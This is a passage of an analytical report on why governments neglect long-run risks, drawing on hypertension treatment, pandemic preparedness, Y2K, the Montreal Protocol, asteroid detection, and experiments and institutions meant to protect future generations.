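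The last number is the weakest. Balas and Boren calculated how quickly the use of nine procedures, including flu vaccination and breast screening, had grown in the United States. At the average pace, a procedure would take 15.6 years after the landmark trial to reach half of eligible patients. They then subtracted the years a finding takes to reach reviews. The 17 years therefore end when half of eligible patients get the procedure, which is an arbitrary cutoff. Averaging the nine procedures also hides large differences between them.

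In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 papers that measured the delay between medical research and its use. Several gave 17 years, but they had measured different parts of the process. Some counted from when research was funded and others from when it was published, and they counted up to a guideline, a product on the market or widespread use. Morris and colleagues concluded that few of the results were comparable and that the papers gave research managers little idea of which delay to shorten.

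Tobacco and blood pressure show how much the measured delay depends on these choices, and why the 17-year average is a poor guide to either case. Official acceptance in the United States came 14 years after the 1950 studies of smoking, but the first national ban on smoking at work came after 54 years. The blood-pressure trial is almost 60 years old, yet only 45 per cent of people with the condition worldwide receive treatment, which is still short of Balas and Boren's halfway mark.

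Some delay is also useful. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that this would prevent sudden death. A trial in 1989 found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Doctors who had waited for the trial were right to do so. Because adopting a treatment sooner can do harm when there isn't yet good evidence for it, it is much safer to shorten the delay after that evidence arrives.

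### Prevention usually costs money, and so does treatment

A government might reasonably neglect prevention because it often doesn't save money. During the 2008 US presidential campaign, candidates from both parties promised that prevention would save money. Joshua Cohen, Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein checked this claim in *Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (2008), using 599 cost-effectiveness studies from 2000 to 2005. Fewer than 20 per cent of the preventive measures saved money. The others improved health at a net cost, and the results for treatments were similar.

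*Return on investment of public health interventions*, a 2017 review by Rebecca Masters and colleagues, seems to contradict this. It covered 52 studies from rich countries with universal healthcare and found a median return of $14.30 for each dollar spent. The review defines the return as:

return = (benefits − costs) / costs

The blood-pressure example shows how both can be right. Suppose the drug and check-ups cost $100 a year. Treating fifty people for ten years costs $50,000 and prevents one heart attack, which would have cost $20,000 to treat. The programme therefore adds $30,000 to medical spending, and Cohen and colleagues would not count it as saving money. But if the person who avoids the heart attack gains five healthy years, each year has cost only $6,000. An economist who values a healthy year at $50,000 would put the total benefit at $270,000 and the return at $4.40 per dollar.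 (These figures ignore discounting, which would reduce the benefit somewhat.)

The value of a preventive treatment depends as much on who gets it as on what it is. For people with a 30 per cent risk over ten years, the same drug prevents one event for about every 17 people treated, at a cost of roughly $17,000, and so saves money even by the strict test. Screening or treating people at very low risk can cost far more than it is worth, so prevention as a whole is neither good nor bad value.

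The two reviews also covered different kinds of prevention. Cohen and colleagues looked mostly at clinical services, such as screening, while Masters and colleagues included laws, taxes and national campaigns, which can reach millions of people at little cost per person. Nationwide programmes had a median return of $27.20 per dollar spent, against $4.10 for local ones. The studies did not all count the same benefits, and these medians are probably too high because researchers are more likely to study and publish successes.

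Prevention can raise medical costs by lengthening lives. Jan Barendregt and colleagues calculated in 1997 that if every Dutch smoker quit, health spending would fall at first but end up higher after about 15 years, because former smokers would live long enough to get other expensive diseases. Hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to let people smoke, and no one requires cancer treatment to pay for itself. A ministry that funds treatments costing $40,000 per healthy year but rejects prevention costing $6,000 therefore violates its own standard, unless it has found something cheaper still. It may reject prevention anyway because five healthy years at $6,000 each take $30,000 from its budget, while the benefit goes to the patient.

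### Why health commitments fail

Governments have repeatedly promised to do better at preventing disease. In their Lancet Commission, Rutter and colleagues trace the failure of these promises to political systems that put economic growth ahead of health. They also blame "profound policy inertia", misinformation and companies' influence on policy. They argue that urging individuals to change achieves too little because people's surroundings largely determine what they eat, drink and smoke and how much they exercise.

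The Commission's account fits tobacco well, since taxes and smoking bans changed smokers' surroundings and the industry fought both. It fits blood-pressure treatment much less well, because no industry loses when a clinic prescribes a second pill, and a government devoted to economic growth should want fewer workers to have strokes. Missing staff and unreliable supplies better explain why this treatment is underused. The account also fits a related measure, reducing salt in processed food, which would lower blood pressure across the population but requires food companies to change their recipes.

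The Commission consulted experts mainly about what to do. Rutter and colleagues interviewed 26 international experts to identify possible actions. Separately, they ran a two-stage survey and a modified Delphi exercise, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's views. The survey and Delphi exercise produced ten objectives for food, energy, and transport and the built environment. In the accepted version of the report, these objectives include making walking and public transport safe and affordable, minimising the production and consumption of tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food, and ending the use of fossil fuels.

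Expert agreement on such goals is useful, but it cannot show which obstacle keeps governments from reaching them. The accepted version also places political and economic systems outside the Commission's scope, which is awkward because the report blames political systems for the problem. It does recommend enforcing existing laws, protecting policymaking from corporate interference and having citizens voice support for measures that work. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the health information network HIFA, objected that the Commission seemed to put the burden on civil society groups, which often lack the capacity for it.

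Promises can also be weak from the start. In 2025, UN members negotiated a declaration on non-communicable diseases that aims for 150 million more people to have their blood pressure under control by 2030. That would raise the total from 320 million to 470 million, about a third of people with high blood pressure. The negotiators dropped an earlier call for taxes on sugary drinks, and, as with the tobacco treaty, governments will face no penalty if they miss the target.

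## Do catastrophes lead to lasting preparation?

After an earthquake or a pandemic, people demand that their government explain why it did not do more. High blood pressure kills people one at a time, and no single death prompts that demand. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied disasters as "focusing events." He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, concentrates that harm in a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. Because everyone finds out together, officials and industries lose their usual chance to decide how to present the problem.

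Birkland found that disasters reliably drew attention but changed policy mainly where an organised group already had proposals to offer. This is less hopeful than the hypothesis that societies learn from disasters. Under that hypothesis, a disaster shows people what protection was missing, they demand it, and it is still in place when the next disaster comes.

COVID-19 fits the definition imperfectly because it spread over months and harmed every country, but it is hard to think of a stronger test. The head of WHO linked it to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and to over $10 trillion in economic losses, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* (2026).

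### What governments knew before 2020

Governments had plenty of warning that they were unprepared for a pandemic. WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic, and in its first report, in September 2019, the board said the world was not prepared, according to CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*. The same year, US officials ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and found that the country could not make enough protective equipment.

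Some of the missing equipment had been stockpiled years earlier but was not replaced or maintained. The US government released about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and replaced few of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while the health department estimated that a severe pandemic could use up 3.5 billion in a year. California spent more than $200 million from 2006 on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks, then stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save about $6 million a year. The state had a budget deficit of roughly $26 billion at the time, but this cut barely reduced it and wasted most of what the state had already spent.

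A small outbreak led South Korea to prepare better. In 2015, MERS, a coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The country had struggled to test people quickly, so it changed the law to let laboratories use unapproved tests in an emergency. This change cost almost nothing to maintain. South Korea authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020 and was soon testing far more people than the United States.

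### Spending since COVID-19

Estimates of the cost of pandemic preparation depend on what they include. WHO and the World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture* (2022) put the need at $31.1 billion a year for poorer countries and international programmes. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommends that international funding be at least $15 billion a year and that every country spend 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its GDP, or $110 billion to $220 billion worldwide.

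The panel cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. The $15 billion would therefore pay for itself if it reduced those losses by just over 2 per cent. Several panel members lead organisations that might receive some of the money, and the average loss depends heavily on rare, severe pandemics that nobody can forecast well. But even if the average loss were only $70 billion a year, a reduction of about 21 per cent would cover the $15 billion.

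Worldwide spending on preparedness and response was just over $100 billion a year from 2016 to 2020. It rose to $267 billion in 2021 and fell to $230 billion in 2022. The 2022 total was enough by the panel's benchmark, but much of it was spent fighting COVID-19 rather than preparing for the next pandemic. The estimates stop in 2022, so they don't show how much of the increase lasted.

Aid for health has dropped back to its 2009 level, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026). The drop matters most in low-income countries, where outside donors paid for 78 per cent of spending on preparedness and response in 2022. These countries spent $3.50 per person that year, compared with $122 in rich countries.

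The main new source of money is the Pandemic Fund, which the G20 countries launched at the World Bank in 2022. The panel had wanted $10 billion a year for it. By June 2026, donors had pledged nearly $3 billion in total, or roughly $800 million a year, and the Pandemic Fund (2026) had awarded $1.4 billion in grants. Most of the $11.5 billion portfolio it advertises is money that governments, lenders and other donors have committed to projects it supports, and they might have spent some of that money anyway.

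Countries applied to the Pandemic Fund for more than six times the money available, so the Fund is not limited by a shortage of willing recipients. Its progress report lists 353 laboratories that its projects built or improved and 2,402 field epidemiologists they trained. These self-reported counts measure what the Fund paid for, not how many outbreaks it stopped. Its income depends on very few donors. In mid-2025 the United States accounted for $667 million of the $1 billion pledged for the next two years, and The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) warned that the Fund's future was uncertain if that money did not arrive.

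### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, is not yet in force. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. After that, 60 countries must ratify it. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. The annex must settle how this will work.

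A country that discovers a dangerous virus can help everyone by publishing its genetic sequence at once, but then it has little left to bargain with. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, because it feared Indonesians could not afford the vaccine. Rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. No one can make a company share a vaccine without knowing that it used the sequence. Drug companies object that registration and contracts would slow research in an emergency.

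Negotiators failed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) in time for the May 2026 assembly. Their ninth round ended that November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they have scheduled three more between January and March. They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Governments are still sending delegations to Geneva but disagree about who should get the vaccines, so forgetfulness does not explain the delay.

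WHO's members have meanwhile strengthened an older treaty, the International Health Regulations. The amended rules took effect in September 2025 and created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not apply to it.

### The American retreat

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. It had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. WHO says the United States still owes about $280 million. American officials acknowledged they had not yet worked out how to replace the data from other countries that could give early warning of a pandemic.

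The US health department also began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, in August 2025. Manufacturers can redesign these vaccines quickly. In 2020, Moderna shipped its first doses for trials about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, which most vaccine researchers dispute. His department still funds research on pandemic vaccines that use older methods, but it has moved away from the type that was fastest to develop in 2020.

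The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. This is partly because outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, so the new laboratories and rules may still have helped. Governments seem to agree that they have not done enough. United Nations members called the world "still insufficiently prepared" in a draft declaration for their September 2026 meeting on pandemics (United Nations, 2026).

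### Attention moves on

One common explanation is that people stop thinking about a disaster once it is over. The G20 panel asserts that political will has waned since COVID-19, but it does not measure this. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought dealing with the coronavirus should be a top priority for the government fell from 78 per cent in 2021 to 26 per cent in 2023. Most of that fall was probably sensible, since far fewer people were dying. The question was also about the current pandemic, and someone could stop worrying about that one and still want to prepare for the next.

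In a 2014 study of American communities, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9 per cent after a flood, then returned to its earlier level within about a decade. People behaved as if a recent flood were better evidence of danger than an old one, although the risk of flooding had not changed. Some residents may also have moved away and been replaced by newcomers who did not know about the flood, so coverage could fall even if those who had lived through it still remembered it.

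Remembering a disaster may not be enough to make people prepare, since people who had been through one allocated no more of a hypothetical budget to preparedness than people who had not.

### Success leaves nothing to see

Preparation can also lose support when it works, because people do not see the damage it prevented and may conclude that it was a waste. This idea, known as the preparedness paradox, is plausible but has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. Such evidence is hard to get because a researcher would have to show that people withdrew support from a measure because it had worked.

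In 2011, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin reported that people were less inclined to buy flood insurance for a house after hearing that earlier storms had left it unharmed. The participants treated a lucky escape as a sign of safety. People may respond to successful protection in the same way, but these experiments, the closest to that question, did not test it.

France's experience after swine flu is often cited as an example. In 2009 the government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about 6 million people. The pandemic turned out to be mild, and critics attacked the health minister for wasting money. The state then had about a billion surgical masks in stock, but by early 2020 it had only 117 million for adults. Embarrassment over 2009 may have made officials reluctant to spend on masks, but they had also moved some of the responsibility to employers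 and destroyed old masks that failed quality tests. The pandemic would have been mild even without the vaccine, but to the public, a danger that never fully arrives looks much the same as one that preparation has averted.

### The year-2000 problem

The year-2000 computer problem is the clearest example of how hard it is to tell these two situations apart. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax.

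A quiet New Year could not settle the matter. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the danger was real and that experts had exaggerated it. If it was real, the repairs had perhaps a 90 per cent chance of preventing serious trouble. If it was exaggerated, there would have been no serious trouble anyway. The chance that the danger was real, given a quiet New Year, is:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

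The harmless outcome should therefore have lowered this person's estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent. To learn more, they would have had to look at the faults engineers found when testing systems beforehand, and at what happened to systems that nobody repaired. The fault could do serious harm. In Sheffield, an unrepaired hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

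Comparisons between countries give slightly more support to sceptics of the Y2K repairs. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures. However, they relied less on computers, and much of their software came from foreign companies that had already fixed it. Many of the repairs were probably necessary, though some of the money was probably wasted. Pandemic planners also struggle to judge whether preparation was necessary when an outbreak fades. Running exercises and comparing similar places that prepared differently can help.

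### Blame can turn people against the measures

After COVID-19, many people blamed the authorities and their measures as well as the virus, whereas few people argue after a flood that levees are harmful. TRT World's *US exits WHO after nearly eight decades* (2026) reports that American officials justified leaving WHO by citing its failures during the pandemic, and that they accused it of obstructing the timely sharing of information. WHO did make serious mistakes. At one point it advised people against wearing masks, and it officially reversed its claim that the virus was not airborne only in 2024. But the United States responded by leaving, so it lost influence over any reform.

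Dawan Africa's *World still vulnerable to major pandemics despite increased health investment, report warns* reports the Monitoring Board's view that politicised health emergencies and attacks on scientific institutions have done lasting damage. American evidence supports this. By late 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. Pew found that the share of Republicans who thought schools should require the measles vaccine fell from 79 per cent in 2019 to 57 per cent in 2023, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Anger over COVID-19 is the most likely explanation, given the timing and the split between the parties, though the surveys cannot prove it. Measles vaccines had nothing to do with the pandemic, so the distrust seems to have spread well beyond the measures that provoked it.

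If so, a focusing event can leave a country less willing to protect itself than it was before. Fading attention and invisible success cannot explain this, because at worst they return a society to where it was before the event.

### Schools that did not collapse

Some disasters do lead to lasting rules. In the early evening of 10 March 1933, an earthquake in Long Beach, California, killed about 120 people and destroyed 70 schools, which were empty because classes had ended for the day. People could see that many children would have died if it had struck a few hours earlier. One month later, the state passed the Field Act, which required state engineers to approve the plans for a public school before it was built and inspectors to check the construction. The act is still in force, and California officials report that no school built under it has collapsed in an earthquake.

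Earlier earthquakes in the same state had led to much less preparation. After the 1906 earthquake and fire, San Francisco required new buildings to withstand stronger sideways forces, then relaxed the requirement over the next two decades. The city's business leaders preferred to talk about the fire, because an earthquake was bad for investment. A 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara led engineers to draft rules for safer buildings. These rules appeared as an optional appendix to a 1927 model code, and few cities adopted them.

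Engineers had a solution ready by 1933, as Birkland's findings would suggest, and the near-death of thousands of children gave legislators a reason to make it compulsory. Shoddy builders had few defenders, so blame did not divide the public as it did after COVID-19. The rules added little to the cost of new schools. Dealing with old schools cost much more, and the state did not force districts to strengthen or abandon all of them until the late 1960s.

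The form of the rule probably mattered as well. The Field Act stays in force unless a legislature repeals it, whereas a stockpile disappears if a legislature fails to fund it. South Korea's law on emergency tests has the same advantage over California's mobile hospitals. Later earthquakes, in 1940, 1952 and 1971, also reminded Californians why they had the Field Act.

Some kinds of pandemic preparation can't take this form, because someone has to keep paying for laboratories and staff, but measures to clean indoor air could. In 2023, ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs to limit the spread of infection. Like the earthquake rules of 1927, it is voluntary unless a government makes it part of a building code.

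## What has made early action possible?

California passed its school-building law a month after an earthquake, but governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. An explanation of neglect has to account for those cases too. The world stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so free-riding, elections and organised opposition do not always prevent early action.

### The ozone layer

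High-altitude ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A chlorine atom survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

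According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told the US Senate that the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer was purely speculative. Americans nevertheless cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. Sunstein points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up a spray can is a small sacrifice.

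European governments did much less. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). American resolve weakened too. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The following year, DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. Sunstein considers its motives unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had made progress on substitutes, which it may have expected to sell more successfully than its foreign rivals. US producers had also already lost much of the American spray market, so they had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for alternatives.

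Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. A panel set up by NASA confirmed the role of CFCs in 1988. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95 per cent cut the Americans wanted and the freeze the Europeans preferred. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs altogether. By then, the chemical company ICI also saw a market in substitutes.

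Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95 per cent. A 2022 United Nations assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

### Trade measures and payments

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have kept using cheap CFCs while other countries protected the ozone layer. The protocol discouraged this by restricting trade between members and non-members in CFCs and, later, in some products containing them. Suppose a country saves $5 million a year by staying out, but loses $500,000 in annual profits from refrigerator exports for each country that joins. Staying out makes money while there are fewer than ten members and loses money once there are more than ten.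 Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive to the countries still outside, which does not happen in ordinary free-riding.

India and China complained, with reason, that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years, during which their consumption could rise up to a limit. In 1990, governments added a fund that pays the extra cost of switching, such as the added expense of a refrigerator factory that does not use CFCs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Payments mattered partly because, as Sunstein notes, skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so many poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty.

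The treaty has also survived at least one serious violation. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years. Air samples can reveal this kind of cheating even when a government does not report it.

### Why the United States wanted this treaty and not Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of how each would affect Americans. The table gives the ozone estimates he cites, which were made at the time. The monetary figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and are in 1985 dollars.

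| Scenario | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if no other country had, like the large country in the earlier example that pays for a shared measure alone. But it still needed a treaty because other countries' emissions were growing. As the last column shows, by 2100 they would have cancelled out nearly everything the United States had achieved by itself.

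The benefit figures are very uncertain because they rest on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and the EPA used a low discount rate. But the conclusion hardly depends on the forecast or the rate. If the average benefit arrived a century later and were discounted by a further 3 per cent a year, the gain from acting alone would still be about $71 billion, more than three times the cost.

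In an influential analysis, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion. Their estimate ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. In the analyses Sunstein considers most influential, the American benefits were far below the costs. Much of the benefit of slower warming would go to other countries, and the treaty placed no limits on emissions from China or India.

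Governments' cost estimates can reflect what they already want to do, so it is risky to explain their decisions by those estimates. For Kyoto, the Clinton administration predicted that an average family would pay $70 to $110 more a year for energy. An industry-funded study, whose figures Sunstein calls "wildly inflated", predicted an average cost of $2,700 a year per household. Ozone is a clearer case because President Reagan's economic advisers found that the benefits of controlling CFCs far outweighed the costs, whether they used the industry's cost estimates or the EPA's.

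Sunstein's account also casts doubt on one piece of evidence against free-riding. Many countries ratified Kyoto after the United States had refused, but some gave up little by doing so. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when they had already fallen to 70 per cent of that level. Germany's emissions had fallen by about 10 per cent, mostly because East German industry had collapsed. Ratifying on these terms does not show much willingness to make sacrifices for other people's benefit.

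Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how many more measures it requires. A small number of companies made CFCs, and replacing the chemicals didn't require people to give up refrigerators or deodorant, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. This difference in scale largely explains the difference in cost that Sunstein stresses, so the two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests.

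### The search for large asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could kill a large part of humanity. The US Congress asked NASA in 1990 to study how to detect such objects, and asked again in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. In 1998, NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids that come near Earth. It reached 90 per cent around 2010. Astronomers have now found about 95 per cent, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

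The asteroid search was worth its cost even if only American lives counted. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so they would account for 40 to 400 of the estimated 1,000 to 10,000 deaths that asteroids cause in an average year. At the $7 million per life US regulators used in the mid-2000s, preventing those American deaths would be worth $280 million to $2.8 billion a year. Preventing fewer than 2 per cent of them would have justified the $4 million a year NASA was then spending on the search.

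A telescope in Arizona can find a dangerous asteroid for everyone, so the asteroid search did not require other countries to cooperate. The economist Scott Barrett calls such protection a "single best effort" good, because the amount the world gets depends on whoever does the most. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the combined efforts of all countries, so one country acting alone achieves much less. The asteroid search also had a numerical target and no organised opponents, and a finished catalogue of asteroids stays useful for decades even if funding stops.

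NASA has done less well with smaller asteroids, which could still destroy a city or a region. In 2005, Congress told it to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but did not at first provide the extra money needed. By 2025, astronomers had found fewer than half. A space telescope designed to find them, costing more than $1 billion, is due to launch in 2027. In 2022, NASA also showed that it could change a small asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

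### Why a list of successes can mislead

The responses to ozone depletion and large asteroids are famous because they worked. Studying only successes makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a cause. Suppose ten features have no effect on success, and each is present in half of all long-run risks. Two successes would still share about two or three of these features on average.

Societies do not always act early, even when a solution is cheap, one country gains from acting alone and opponents are weak. Protecting the ozone layer and detecting asteroids had these advantages, but so does treating high blood pressure, and more than three-quarters of people with that condition do not have it under control. The difference may be that protecting the ozone layer depended mostly on a few chemical companies, and detecting asteroids on a few telescopes, whereas controlling blood pressure requires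 clinics to keep seeing hundreds of millions of patients. Pandemic preparedness also requires continuous work from many organisations, and it has fared badly too.

Copying the form of a successful treaty is not enough either. Like the ozone negotiators, the climate negotiators agreed on a general convention first and a protocol with numerical limits later, and they gave poorer countries easier terms. But they left out the trade restrictions, and their problem was far more expensive to solve.

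Luck also played a part. If DuPont's substitutes had failed, or the Antarctic hole had appeared ten years later, the American spray ban might now look like an overreaction to a speculative theory. Favourable costs and few opponents probably make early action much more likely, but two successes are too few to show how much each factor contributes.

### Can voting protect later generations?

People who supported the ozone treaty were protecting themselves and their children as well as strangers in the distant future. For *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game that separates the two motives. Evonomics reports that the players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

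Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation, there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows. Players gain nothing from protecting the pool, because they play only once.

When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but this was not enough to sustain the pools. Of 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only 4 had survived the first, and none was left by the fourth. In another 20 games, each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

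Much of the difference comes from how many fair players each rule requires. If fair players take 10 units each and greedy players take 20, a single greedy player brings the total to 60 and destroys the pool. Without voting, all five players must therefore be fair. When 68 per cent of players are fair, the chance of that is about 15 per cent. Under median voting, three fair players are enough, and the chance of at least three is about 81 per cent. Voting also reassured people that others could not take advantage of them, and the share of fair players rose to 88 per cent, which raises the chance of at least three to nearly 99 per cent.

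The vote had to bind all five players, because when it covered only three, the other two could still empty the pool. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games and found that 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations with full voting, but only 1.5 per cent with partial voting. The Montreal Protocol's near-universal membership is closer to full voting, and the Kyoto Protocol's membership is closer to partial voting.

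*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports a later experiment with 415 people, in which some groups were told only that the safe limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Without a vote, groups preserved the pool 17 per cent of the time when they knew the exact limit and 23 per cent when they did not. With a vote, the figures were 88 and 85 per cent. Hauser worked on both experiments, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

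Other arrangements have worked less well. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (2020), Lohse and Waichman let members of a generation punish one another, but this only partly sustained cooperation. Balmford and colleagues cite another experiment in which cooperation fell when players elected representatives to decide for them, as voters do in most democracies.

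These games also leave out much of what makes real politics hard. A player in the second experiment who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. Everyone knew exactly how to protect the pool, no company campaigned to empty it, and players had nothing else to vote on. The results show that majority rule can turn existing goodwill towards later generations into protection for them, but not how much of that goodwill would remain if protection cost each voter $1,000.

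Instead of voting, a group could have someone speak for the future. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested this in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. In some three-person groups, they assigned one member to represent later generations. About 60 per cent of those groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of groups without a representative.

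### Bodies that represent the future

Several countries have created such deputies. Caney's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* gives the dates of most of them and notes that such bodies have often been short-lived.

| Body | Main powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future (1993) | Members of parliament study long-run issues and respond to government reports on the future | Still exists, with little direct role in lawmaking |
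| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills | Ended in 2006 |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Could investigate complaints, join lawsuits and ask authorities to suspend harmful projects | Parliament abolished the post in 2011 and replaced it with a weaker deputy |
| UK Climate Change Committee (2008) | Recommends legal limits on emissions and reports on progress | Still exists, and governments have generally adopted its limits |
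| Welsh Future Generations Commissioner (2015) | Reviews public bodies, which must follow its recommendations or have good reason not to | Still exists, with mixed results |

The Israeli commission's power to ask for time gave it influence over legislation, because a delay near a deadline can kill a bill. Some members of parliament came to resent the interference, and when the first commissioner's term ended, parliament did not appoint another. In Hungary, the ombudsman handled hundreds of complaints, mostly about the local environment, before the Fidesz party won the 2010 election and abolished the post. Neither body lasted long enough for anyone to measure its effect on later generations.

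Finland's committee has lasted more than 30 years, perhaps partly because no one sees it as a threat. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio concluded in 2020 that it had helped parliament discuss long-term issues with the government but had limited influence on decisions.

The Welsh commissioner is part of a larger reform, a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The law's supporters often cite the Welsh government's decision in 2019 not to build a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, which the commissioner had opposed. The road's cost and the damage it would do to wetlands were enough reason to reject it, so the law's contribution is uncertain. Also in 2019, a judge refused to let campaigners use the law to challenge a school closure, calling the law's main duty deliberately vague and aspirational. In a 2025 review, the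 Auditor General for Wales found examples of better planning, but not the change across the whole public sector that the law was meant to bring.

The UK Climate Change Committee has the best record of the five. It recommends a cap on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance. If the government proposes a different cap, it must explain why. Parliament then votes on the government's proposal. Britain met its first three caps, which covered 2008 to 2022. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan reported in 2021 that politicians from all the main parties used the committee's analysis in debates. Courts have also enforced the law behind the caps, ruling in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting them were inadequate.

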